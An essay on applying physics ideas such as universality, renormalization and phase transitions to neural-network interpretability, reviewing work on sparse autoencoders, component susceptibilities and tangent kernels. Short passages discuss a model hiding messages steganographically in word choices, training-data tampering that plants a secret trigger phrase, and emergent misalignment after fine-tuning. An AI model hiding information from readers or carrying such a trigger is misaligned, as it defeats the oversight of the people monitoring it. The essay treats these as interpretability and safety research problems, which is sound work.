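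Greenspan and colleagues don't expect networks in general to show universality or criticality. They see no fundamental reason why the space of network descriptions should contain the fixed points that define universality classes in physics. Even if it does, it is unclear how close to a fixed point a network must be to belong to its class, or whether further training would move it out of that class. They also describe a more modest property that researchers could test, which is that small changes to the data, initialization or architecture within one family of models should not radically change which features matter most.

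The second premise is more doubtful. The three-dimensional Ising class has two relevant parameters, but Greenspan and colleagues warn that even a coarse description of a network may need many features, because the data and the representations are high-dimensional. Peraza Coppola and colleagues' theory of learning curves also counts against the premise, since almost every interaction in it is relevant.

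Suppose that a language model answers 1,000 unrelated factual questions and gets 900 right. Its accuracy is a single number, but specifying which 100 answers are wrong takes about 464 bits, more than two or three parameters of ordinary precision can hold. Fewer bits would be enough if the errors had a common cause, for instance if the model failed on every question about events after a certain date, but we would have to discover that cause in the particular model.

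Greenspan and colleagues reply that any large reduction in the number of dimensions would be useful in practice. The reply is reasonable, since a few thousand features are easier to study than billions of weights. But it also weakens the conclusion, because a description with thousands of features is very different from the two numbers that place a magnet near its critical point.

### Distance and scale in a network

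Measuring relevant parameters requires first deciding what to coarse-grain. In a magnet, scale means distance, and forces act mainly between neighbours. In a network, two things might count as close if they are neighbouring pixels or tokens, are linked in a graph of the data, or have high similarity under a kernel. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for scale, including the length of the context and the order of the kernel's eigenvalues. They suspect that the right choice, if there is one, combines several of these.

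A bad choice can make the coarse description useless. In the two-dimensional Ising model, one can keep some of the spins and average exactly over the rest. The result is correct, but it contains direct interactions between distant spins, so it is no simpler than the original. Deleting those interactions makes the description local again, but its predictions are no longer exact. Whether a procedure is local can also depend on the variables. Greenspan and colleagues mention a smoothing procedure that is local in one mathematical form of the critical Ising model but non-local when translated back into spins. This is a serious difficulty for networks, because rotating the units can leave the information in a layer unchanged.

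Networks also have less room for coarse-graining. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (RG stands for renormalization group), the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman (2017) stresses that universality depends on a wide gap between the spacing of atoms and the scale of the whole system, with no characteristic lengths in between. Going from an atomic spacing of 10⁻¹⁰ metres to a millimetre takes about 15 rounds of blocking by three. Over those rounds, the slowest-fading irrelevant parameter in the three-dimensional Ising class shrinks to about a millionth of its starting value. A text of 1,000 tokens allows only six rounds, which at the same rate would leave 0.4%. Text also has characteristic lengths in between, such as those of words, sentences and paragraphs.

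Batterman notes that in physics it hardly matters which averaging rule one uses, and he regards this as another sign that phase transitions are stable under changes of detail. Researchers could run a similar check on networks by applying several coarse-graining methods to one model and seeing whether they keep the same features. In one large comparison, sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features, so they would fail this check for individual features. They might still pass it for groups of features that cover the same subspace.

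### Questions about particular facts

Even if the first three premises were true, universal quantities would leave out much of what people want to know about a model, such as which facts it has stored or what goal it pursues.

A thought experiment shows that the gap is one of principle. Suppose we swap the tokens for "Paris" and "Rome" throughout a language model's training text, swap their initial weights too, and train a second model in the same way. Each training step then does the same thing in both models, apart from the swap. The loss curves, the eigenvalues of the weight matrices and any critical exponents are therefore identical, as is every other quantity that ignores the token labels. Yet one model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the other completes it with "Rome".

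Some questions don't depend on such labels. Researchers may want to know whether a model would improve with more data, how strongly it responds to small changes in its input, or whether training is approaching an abrupt change. The fourth premise is plausible for these questions.

A definition from Woodward (2023), *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, lets us judge the premise separately for each question about a network. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them makes no difference to it once the high-level variables are fixed. Given the pressure, density and velocity of water in a pipe, the arrangement of its molecules makes almost no difference to the flow. But the equations of flow still need the water's viscosity, which depends on the molecules. Woodward therefore treats the independence of a high-level theory as a matter of degree and relative to what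 the theory has to explain. A summary of a network might make the individual weights irrelevant to its average loss but not to its answer to a question about France.

Conditional irrelevance requires neither a critical point nor a universality class. Water in a pipe, for example, shows it without being near a critical point. A researcher could look for a set of features in one network that makes everything else irrelevant to one outcome, without assuming that any other network shares them. This allows a weaker argument for interpretability without the first premise.

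### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues call their version of this programme scale-aware interpretability. They distinguish implicit renormalization, in which the network itself coarse-grains information during training or while processing an input, from explicit renormalization, in which a researcher uses a tool to coarse-grain the network afterwards.

Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, a common type of image generator. To train one, engineers gradually add noise to images, and a network learns to reverse the process. Noise wipes out textures and edges first and the overall composition last, so the noise level acts as a scale. When the network generates an image, it produces the composition first, then the finer detail. The parallel with physics is inexact because generation is a learned process that works on individual images, whereas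 renormalization acts on a description of a whole system.

Sparse autoencoders are an example of the explicit kind. Enlarging the dictionary may split a feature for scientists in general into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, so dictionary size sets the resolution of the description. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's finest resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned. A tool with higher resolution could show distinctions that aren't in the network.

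A complete method would start from a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, meaning measurable quantities that the simplified description has to preserve within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything it had discarded. The property that makes such a bound possible is separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. If *c* stands for the features the method keeps and *f* for the detail it discards, the proposed guarantee for an observable *X* is

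|*X*(*c*, *f* + δ) − *X*(*c*, *f*)| ≤ ε

for every permitted change δ. With ε = 0, this is Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

For example, let *X* be the log-odds that a model complies with a dangerous request, and let ε be 0.1. If the model has a 1% probability of complying, no permitted change to the discarded detail could raise this above about 1.1%. Such a guarantee would be valuable because it covers changes that nobody has tested. According to Greenspan and colleagues, current tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or human readability and can't offer guarantees about what they miss.

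Proving such a bound for a deep network is hard. The obvious method is to find the most that each layer can amplify a change and multiply the results. In the nine-layer linear network described earlier, each layer can at most double a change, so this method gives a factor of 512. The true maximum is only about 5.1, because different layers stretch different directions the most. This bound is about a hundred times too large, and it gets looser with depth. A useful bound would need information about how the layers combine.

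Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous guarantees first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They model their plan on the recent history of sparse autoencoders. In 2022, researchers used small networks to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Within about a year, others were using sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in language models. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with a small network trained on data with a known hierarchy, then develop a general tool for real models. They acknowledge that such a tool may require too much computation for the largest models, and that guarantees from idealized cases may weaken in realistic ones.

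### Rare behaviour in the discarded detail

A coarse description preserves what usually matters, but safety often depends on rare events. Suppose one direction in a network's activations has the value 10 on one input in a million and 0 on all others. Its standard deviation is 0.01, so a method that ranks directions by how much they vary would put it near the bottom and discard it. If this direction adds its value directly to the output, discarding it causes an average squared error of only 0.0001, but on the one input where it is active, the output is wrong by 10. A test on 100,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of never activating it, but a model that handles a billion requests would activate it about a thousand times.

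The form of the guarantee therefore matters. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound on the discarded detail is achievable and a strict bound on every component is the ideal. In this example, a probabilistic bound could hold even if the rare input still produced the wrong output.

One remedy is to rank directions by their effect on the observable instead of their variance. A researcher who raised the value of the rare direction would see the output change and keep the direction. But small test changes can miss an effect that has a threshold. If the output responds only when the value exceeds 5, raising it from 0 to 1 does nothing. Testing combinations is even harder, because 1,000 discarded directions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the directions in any of these might affect the output only when changed together. Greenspan and colleagues want a mathematical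 bound because it would cover all the combinations at once.

Detail that looks like noise can also carry information. They cite worries about steganography, in which a model hides information in apparently random choices of words. Ten free choices between two synonyms can encode any of 1,024 messages. A description of only the text's topic and grammar would leave out these choices, even though they matter most to a reader who knows the code.

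A related problem in physics is that some parameters are irrelevant in the technical sense but can't be set to zero. Physicists call them dangerously irrelevant. One example, above four dimensions, is the coefficient of the cubic term in the equation for the mean-field magnet. This term keeps the magnetization finite below the critical temperature, and the magnetization is inversely proportional to the square root of the coefficient. If the coefficient is a hundred times smaller, the magnetization is ten times as large, and without the term nothing limits it. Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features among the ways their method could fail, and conclude that researchers have to choose their observables carefully. This is difficult if nobody has thought to measure the behaviour they fear.

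### Sensitivity near a critical point

In physics, universality is most striking at critical points, but systems also respond most strongly to small changes there. This complicates an argument that uses universality to justify ignoring detail.

For example, suppose that a slight change to the atoms of the mean-field magnet, such as a weak extra force, raises the critical temperature by 0.1%. At half the critical temperature, the magnetization is 0.96, and the change raises it by only 0.02%. At 0.999 of the critical temperature, the same change raises the magnetization from 0.055 to 0.077, or about 40%. Lowering the critical temperature by 0.1% instead would remove the magnetization altogether.

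Yet the critical exponents stay exactly the same. Details that we can ignore when predicting an exponent may therefore be essential for predicting an actual value. The proposed guarantee concerns actual values, such as the odds that a model complies with a request, so it would be hardest to obtain where critical universality is strongest.

Separation of scales doesn't need a critical point, though. Greenspan and colleagues note that other fixed points also organize the parameters into relevant and irrelevant ones, typically with finite correlation lengths and a smoother dependence on the parameters. A network far from any transition could therefore allow tight bounds without having any critical exponents. Greenspan and colleagues also suggest using signs of criticality to warn of conditions under which a model's behaviour could be fragile. This is a sensible use of the physics, but it makes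 closeness to a critical point a reason to examine a network's details, whereas the original argument treated it as a reason to ignore them.

Insensitivity alone is not enough either. In an untrained network in the ordered phase, with χ = 0.9, the difference between two nearly identical signals (measured by 1 − *c*) shrinks to 0.5% of its value over 50 layers. Bounding the effect of any small detail in the early layers of such a network is easy, but only because the network also loses the differences between its inputs. A useful model has to respond strongly to some small differences, such as the word "not" in an instruction, and ignore others. A guarantee therefore has to distinguish between the two kinds of difference, which a single measure of sensitivity can't do.

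### Explaining a pattern and explaining one system

Philosophers of science have debated what universality explains. Batterman uses rainbows to distinguish two questions. The first is why a particular rainbow has the spacing and brightness it has, and the answer may involve the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. The second is why all rainbows show the same pattern even though the drops differ. Batterman thinks that even a complete list of answers to the first question, one for each rainbow, might not answer the second.

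On this account, universality is a kind of stability. Imagine gradually changing one magnet into another, with a parameter λ that runs from 0 for the first to 1 for the second. If both belong to the same universality class, the magnetization *M* near the critical point keeps the same form throughout:

*M* = *a* · *m*₀(*bh*, *ct*),

where *h* is the magnetic field, *t* is the distance from the critical temperature, and *m*₀ is the function for the first magnet. Only the constants *a*, *b* and *c*, which are metric factors, depend on λ. Renormalization explains why the function survives the change.

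Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher on why calculation can't replace such an explanation. Fisher wrote that even if a large enough computer solved the equations of quantum mechanics for a material and produced the right exponent, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Similarly, interpretability researchers already know every weight in a model and can calculate every output exactly, but this alone doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does.

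The dispute is about what makes a simplified model explanatory. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) discuss a crude simulation in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid. It looks nothing like a real fluid, yet it reproduces the way a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. They argue that the simulation is explanatory because renormalization shows that the details that distinguish it from real fluids are irrelevant. A full explanation, they say, has to do more than identify features the two share. It also has to show why those features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details don't matter, and why such different systems share the features.

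*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange, 2015) raises three objections. First, if the simulation explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should also explain the simulation, which no scientist would accept. Second, belonging to the class seems to be just another common feature. Third, an explanation based on a symmetry can be complete without explaining why the symmetry exists. *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* (Reutlinger, 2016) also defends the view that these explanations work by identifying what different systems have in common.

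*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers the first objection by pointing out that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the simulation or any particular fluid. It concedes that belonging to a class may count as a common feature, but adds that citing this feature explains little without an account of why the other details don't matter. This reply seems right about patterns, but it also shows a limit of such explanations. On either side's view, membership in a universality class doesn't explain why water's critical temperature is about 374 °C.

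The same limit applies to networks. A universality class might explain why models with different random seeds improve at the same rate with more data, but not why one of them refuses a harmless request. To explain the refusal, we need the details that make a difference in that model, which an explanation by universality leaves out.

The debate bears more directly on toy models. Researchers study small networks that do modular addition partly in the hope of learning about language models. By Batterman and Rice's standard, they would have to show that the differences in size, data and task don't matter, and nobody has a renormalization argument that shows this. Lange's and Reutlinger's emphasis on common features suggests a less demanding standard. It might be enough to show that the language model contains the same mechanism as the toy model, which researchers can test by looking for the mechanism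 and intervening on it.

### What transfers between models

If two networks have the same critical exponents, we can study the first to learn how certain averages in the second change near a transition. Shared features or circuits would help in a different way, because a finding about one component of the first network could guide the search for its counterpart in the second.

| | Same critical exponents | Same feature or circuit |
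|---|---|---|
| What we can predict about the second network | How fast a quantity grows or fades near the transition | What one component responds to and what it does |
| What we still have to measure | The metric factors and the distance from the critical point | Where the component is and whether removing it has the same effect |
| What remains unknown | Which features the network contains | Everything that the two networks don't share |

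For most interpretability questions, shared features would be more useful, because researchers could check a new model for known features instead of starting an open-ended search. Suppose someone has worked out how one model recognizes that a user is asking for medical advice. In the next model, they could look for a component that responds to the same texts, remove it, and see whether the answers change in the same way. If this worked reliably, each new model would take less effort to analyze than the last.

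Similar networks often share only a family of solutions, so knowing the family narrows the search but doesn't identify a particular network's solution. In the modular-addition networks, knowing that a network uses the Fourier algorithm reduces the problem to finding its frequencies. If it uses five of the 56 available, identifying them takes about 22 bits of information. Like metric factors, the frequencies have to be found separately for each network. They affect, for example, which wrong answers score closest to the correct one.

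The evidence for shared features is also uneven. In the comparison of GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, about 4% of the neurons in the small version had close counterparts in the other models. A finding about a randomly chosen neuron would therefore rarely transfer to a single neuron in another model, although it might transfer to a combination of neurons.

Transfer helps least with behaviour peculiar to one model. If someone has tampered with a model's training data so that a secret phrase changes its answers, an untampered model will have no counterpart to the circuit responsible. Comparing the two models could still help, since a component without a counterpart would be a natural place to look. But in GPT-2 small, comparing individual neurons would leave about 35,000 candidates, almost all of them probably harmless.

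## Transition measurements as interpretability tools

Methods from the physics of phase transitions could help explain individual networks even if networks don't share universality classes. Researchers have adapted several of these methods to neural networks and compared some existing interpretability tools with them. A useful tool has to reveal something previously unknown about a network and work on models of realistic size.

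| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Phase diagram of superposition | How often each feature occurs and how much it matters | Whether the network drops the feature, gives it its own dimension or stores it with others |
| Component susceptibilities | A trained network and samples of text | How each attention head responds to each kind of text |
| Order parameters for fine-tuning | Text that the model writes at successive checkpoints | When its behaviour changes, and in what respects |
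| Autoencoder dictionaries of several sizes | A layer's activations | Candidate features at different levels of detail |
| Tangent kernel | Gradients of the outputs for a set of inputs | Patterns across inputs, as candidate features |

### The phase diagram of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied superposition, the overlapping storage of features, by training small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Each feature had a sparsity, the probability that it was absent from an input, and an importance, the weight of its error in the loss. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing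 in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

The smallest version has two features and one dimension. The network computes *h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and reconstructs each feature as ReLU(*w*ᵢ*h* + *b*ᵢ). Each feature is present with probability *p*, and when present, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*. There are three natural solutions.

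| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | What the network does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Drops the second feature | *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) |
| (0, 1) | Drops the first feature | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 |
| (1, −1) | Stores both in opposite directions | (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 |

The network's best guess for a dropped feature is its average value, so the loss is the feature's variance times its importance. If the network stores both features and only one is present, the ReLU sets the other output to zero and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when both are present, which happens with probability *p*². Storing both is therefore better than dropping one only if the features are rare enough. For equally important features, storing both gives a loss of 0.083 when *p* is 0.5, compared with 0.104 for dropping one. When *p* is 0.8, storing both gives 0.213 and dropping one gives 0.107.

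The best solution changes at *p* = 4/7 (about 0.57) if the features are equally important, and at 0.16 if one is ten times as important as the other. The third loss assumes zero biases. Small positive biases lower it a little, so the exact boundaries are slightly higher. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point of a grid of importances and sparsities, and found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes, as in the calculated diagram.

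*Toy Models of Superposition* describes the change as first-order because the losses of two separate solutions cross. The paper uses "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, rather than one that appears only in the limit of infinite size. A network with two weights can change this abruptly because the jump is in the weights that minimize the loss. The rule that finite systems change smoothly applies to averages over many fluctuating states, such as the magnetization of a magnet at a positive temperature.

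In this case, a phase description does predict internal structure. Given *p* and *I*, we can predict the weights that training should find, apart from an overall sign. But Elhage and colleagues knew both numbers because they had invented the features. In a language model, we would have to find the features before we could measure how often they occur, and finding them is the problem interpretability is trying to solve.

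The toy model motivates using sparse autoencoders on real models, and it also suggests how a network should handle noise. Each active feature slightly activates the features it overlaps with, so the network should damp small disturbances along a feature's direction but respond to large ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who perturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence of this feature-specific error correction. Their result is consistent with superposition, but it doesn't test where the boundaries between the three outcomes lie.

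Storing overlapping features is also easier than computing with them, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such computation even in toy networks. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a task in which a network with 50 units must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2026 that the trained network mostly exploits a mixing term instead of computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then penalized the fourth power of each error instead of its square, and got a network that does compute in superposition. This plausibly worked because a hundred errors of 0.1 produce the same total squared loss as a single error of 1, but only a hundredth of the fourth-power loss. Approximating every feature then becomes better than computing half of them well and ignoring the rest.

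### Susceptibilities of model components

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart of magnetic susceptibility for parts of a network. A slight change in the data plays the role of the magnetic field. The data distribution *q* becomes (1 − *h*)*q* + *hq*′, where *h* is small and *q*′ might be computer code or legal text. The susceptibility measures how a single component, usually an attention head, responds to this change.

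The method treats the weights as fluctuating around their trained values, and samples them with the same kind of random walk that researchers use to estimate the local learning coefficient. Let φ be the increase in loss when only the component's own weights fluctuate. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with *h*, divided by a constant, and it equals

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*),

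where Δ*L* is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original mixture. The formula needs only the fluctuations of the original network, so researchers don't have to retrain it on the changed data.

The new text can be as small as a single token in its context. Suppose one weight differs from its trained value by *v*, which raises the average loss by *v*² and the loss on a particular token by *kv*². The susceptibility χ for that token is −(*k* − 1) times the variance of *v*². If *k* is 3, the token depends on this weight more than most tokens do, and χ is negative. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token. If *k* is −1, disturbing the weight makes the token easier to predict, and χ is positive, which they interpret as suppression. However, a token with *k* = 0 doesn't depend on the weight but still has a positive χ, so a positive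 sign alone doesn't establish suppression.

Baker and colleagues computed these responses for a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the combinations of responses that varied most.

| Principal component | Share of variance in layers 1 and 2 | Interpretation |
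|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% and 99.14% | All heads together distinguish word endings from word starts |
| Second | 1.83% and 0.39% | Separates the heads of the induction circuit from the others |
| Third | 0.73% and 0.11% | Partly separates the heads that match brackets |

The second component separated every head that an earlier study had assigned to the induction circuit from the rest. The circuit also appeared in this component in three more networks trained from different seeds. The method therefore recovered a known circuit without being told which heads belonged to it. An unknown circuit would be harder to recognize, because this component accounts for under 2% of the variance in one layer and under 0.4% in the other. Baker and colleagues could also check their interpretation against earlier work. The analysis also suggested that the heads outside the circuit tend to suppress the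 repeated sequences that the circuit promotes, which is a less familiar result.

Ablation, a standard way to test what a component does, removes the component and measures the change in loss. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation token by token, for two heads and two kinds of text, and found negligible correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. Two noisy measurements would also be uncorrelated, but susceptibilities recovered the same circuit in four networks, which noise wouldn't do. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in a head's susceptibilities but not in the effects of ablating it. A more decisive test would be to train the network a little further on slightly changed data and see whether susceptibilities or ablation better predicted which heads changed.

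### Hundreds of clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated the responses of all its attention heads to 780,000 tokens in context and linked tokens with similar responses. They found 510 clusters of tokens with many links inside the cluster and few to the outside.

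Many clusters reflect a token's function more than its identity. The asterisk belongs to one set of clusters when it means multiplication and to another when it marks emphasis in formatted text. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their examples.

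This inventory is much richer than the handful of patterns found in the smaller transformer, but it doesn't show how the model makes the distinctions it lists. In Gordon and colleagues' theory, the response to each token is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data, and the weights depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore cluster together in any model that has learned those patterns.

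To test this, they took the clusters from the 14-million-parameter model and checked whether the same tokens were still close together in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. They were, unlike random sets of tokens. All these models learned from the same collection of text, so the result is evidence that they pick up common patterns in the data, but it doesn't show that they process those patterns with similar circuits. When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models probably distinguish more patterns, so the decline may be a limitation of the method. Sampling is harder with more weights, and distances between longer lists of responses are noisier. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

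Gordon and colleagues also compared the 510 clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M and found a matching feature for 259 clusters (50.8%). The comparison is imperfect because the features come from a different model, and because the clustering assigns each token to at most one cluster, while several autoencoder features can be active on the same token. A cluster without a match may therefore still correspond to something real.

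### Order parameters for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. If those examples are harmful in one narrow way, the model sometimes also becomes harmful in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied when this change happens by measuring how much the distribution of a model's answers changed between checkpoints. They also defined order parameters as questions in plain English, which another language model answered about each output. The behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the size of the gradient alone would suggest.

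Arnold and Lörch also calculated how much of the total change in the answers each order parameter captured. The order parameters measured aspects of the answers such as alignment and verbosity.

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and long | 80% | 40% |
| Harmless and short | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful and long | 0% | 10% |
| Harmful and short | 0% | 30% |

One measure of the total change is the share of answers that would have to move from one category to another, which is 40%. The share of harmful answers rises from 0% to 40%, so harmfulness captures all of the change. The share of long answers falls from 80% to 50%, so length captures three quarters of it, even though length isn't what makes the new answers dangerous. These two fractions of the change add up to more than 100% because the properties overlap. An order parameter that captures a large fraction therefore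 tracks the change well but doesn't necessarily identify its cause.

This approach uses only the network's outputs, so it can describe a change in behaviour but can't locate it inside the network. Researchers could combine it with susceptibilities by measuring how each component's responses change between checkpoints before and after the transition. As with grokking, a rapid change during training isn't enough to establish a phase transition in the strict sense.

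### Feature splitting as a test of scale

Greenspan and colleagues compare the splitting of features in larger autoencoder dictionaries to renormalization, but they say that dictionary size is not itself the scale they have in mind. Some experimental evidence supports this caution.

In the block-spin procedure for a magnet, each small block belongs to exactly one larger block. If dictionary size worked like resolution, each item in a large dictionary would be part of a single item in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to compare dictionaries of different sizes, using eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 items, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

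One experiment added items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the enlarged dictionary reconstructed the activations. Some items improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others duplicated existing items, so adding them made the reconstruction worse, but they could replace the items they duplicated. The first group is compatible with the scale analogy, since a coarse description leaves out detail. The second group includes items produced by ordinary splitting, but some of its items closely resembled several items in the smaller dictionary.

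Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six items, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have one item for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active at a time. Autoencoder training penalizes active items, so it favours the second solution. With five properties of three values each, the smaller dictionary would have 15 items and the larger 243. In this case the larger dictionary describes the same objects in another way, with no finer detail. "Blue square" belongs equally to "blue" and to "square".

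Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. An item for Einstein decomposed into items for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They argue that autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further, because small dictionaries are incomplete and the items in large ones can often be broken down. They don't know whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

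### Nested dictionaries

Larger dictionaries can also change what their general items mean, through an effect researchers call feature absorption. If a dictionary has one item for punctuation marks and another for commas, both should be active on a comma. But training often produces a comma item that includes the punctuation direction, so one active item is enough. The punctuation item then responds to every punctuation mark except the comma.

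*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka autoencoders, which address the problem by nesting dictionaries of increasing size. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own items. Suppose that a comma's activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for punctuation and one for commas, and that the smallest dictionary contains only the punctuation item. The smallest dictionary's squared reconstruction error is then 1 if that item is active and 2 if it is silent. Absorption still uses one fewer active item, but it now also increases the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty on active items is large.

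In a synthetic test with known general and specific features, a Matryoshka autoencoder avoided the absorption seen in a standard autoencoder. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes benchmark results on Gemma-2-2B, where the Matryoshka autoencoder substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition compared with other autoencoders, while keeping reconstruction competitive. It was also usually best or nearly best at detecting known concepts with only a few items and at removing a chosen concept from the model. These results only compare autoencoders with one another, so they don't show whether any would beat an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations to detect a labelled property.

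Nesting makes the analogy with scale more accurate, because general items keep their meaning as the dictionary grows. But the designers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the levels don't necessarily correspond to levels of organization in the network. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will find the same features in a second training run or at a different sparsity.

### Features from the tangent kernel

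Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculated the neural tangent kernel of trained networks and examined its leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input in a dataset. Training changes the network's outputs in similar ways for inputs with similar numbers, so Lin conjectured that the leading eigenvectors might correspond to features. The theory of lazy training inspired the idea but doesn't justify it, because the networks in these experiments don't train lazily.

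The first test used a network with one hidden layer that adds numbers modulo 29. Earlier work had shown that such a network uses all 14 available frequencies. The largest eigenvalues formed two groups of 56. The first group matched waves in the two input numbers *a* and *b*, and the second matched waves in *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The overlap was 27.5 out of a possible 28 for *a* and 26.5 for *a* + *b*, compared with about 1.8 for random directions.

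Only the second group is evidence of learning. The first was already present before training, because of how the network receives its inputs and because the task treats all numbers alike. The second group's match with *a* + *b* grew during training, fastest around when the network began to generalize. Calculating the kernel doesn't require knowing the algorithm, although Lin needed to know it to interpret the eigenvectors.

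A transformer trained on the same task used only two frequencies, 1 and 12, which depend on the random seed. The five leading eigenvectors for its output layer contained nearly all of the four corresponding waves in *a* + *b*, with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4. The network's universality class, if it had one, would not determine this kind of detail.

Storing every gradient becomes impractical in language models. For 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 possible outputs, the gradients would take up 40,000 gigabytes. Lin used an iterative method that finds the leading eigenvectors without storing the gradients, and applied it to Gemma-3-270M, a model with 270 million parameters. The dataset was 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories, and the target features were grammatical properties of the next word.

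At each of the model's 18 layers, Lin compared the 25 leading kernel eigenvectors with the 25 leading directions from PCA on its activations. For each property, Lin chose the best direction on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Property of the next word | Tangent kernel | PCA on activations |
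|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel scored higher than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, with an average lead of 0.03 across all 14. Part of this lead could come from the choice of properties. They describe the word the model is about to produce, and the kernel uses gradients of the model's outputs, whereas PCA uses only the activations at each layer. Properties of earlier words or of the whole passage would make a fairer test.

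Lin didn't include sparse autoencoders in the comparison, because about 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one. An autoencoder trained beforehand on other text would avoid this problem. A probe trained on the same labelled passages would be another useful benchmark, because it would show how much of the available information the kernel misses. The probe would probably score higher than either method, since it can use the labels to construct a direction instead of choosing from a fixed list. The evidence is also only correlational, since Lin didn't test whether changing the network along a kernel direction would change the grammar of its output. An ablation experiment could test this.
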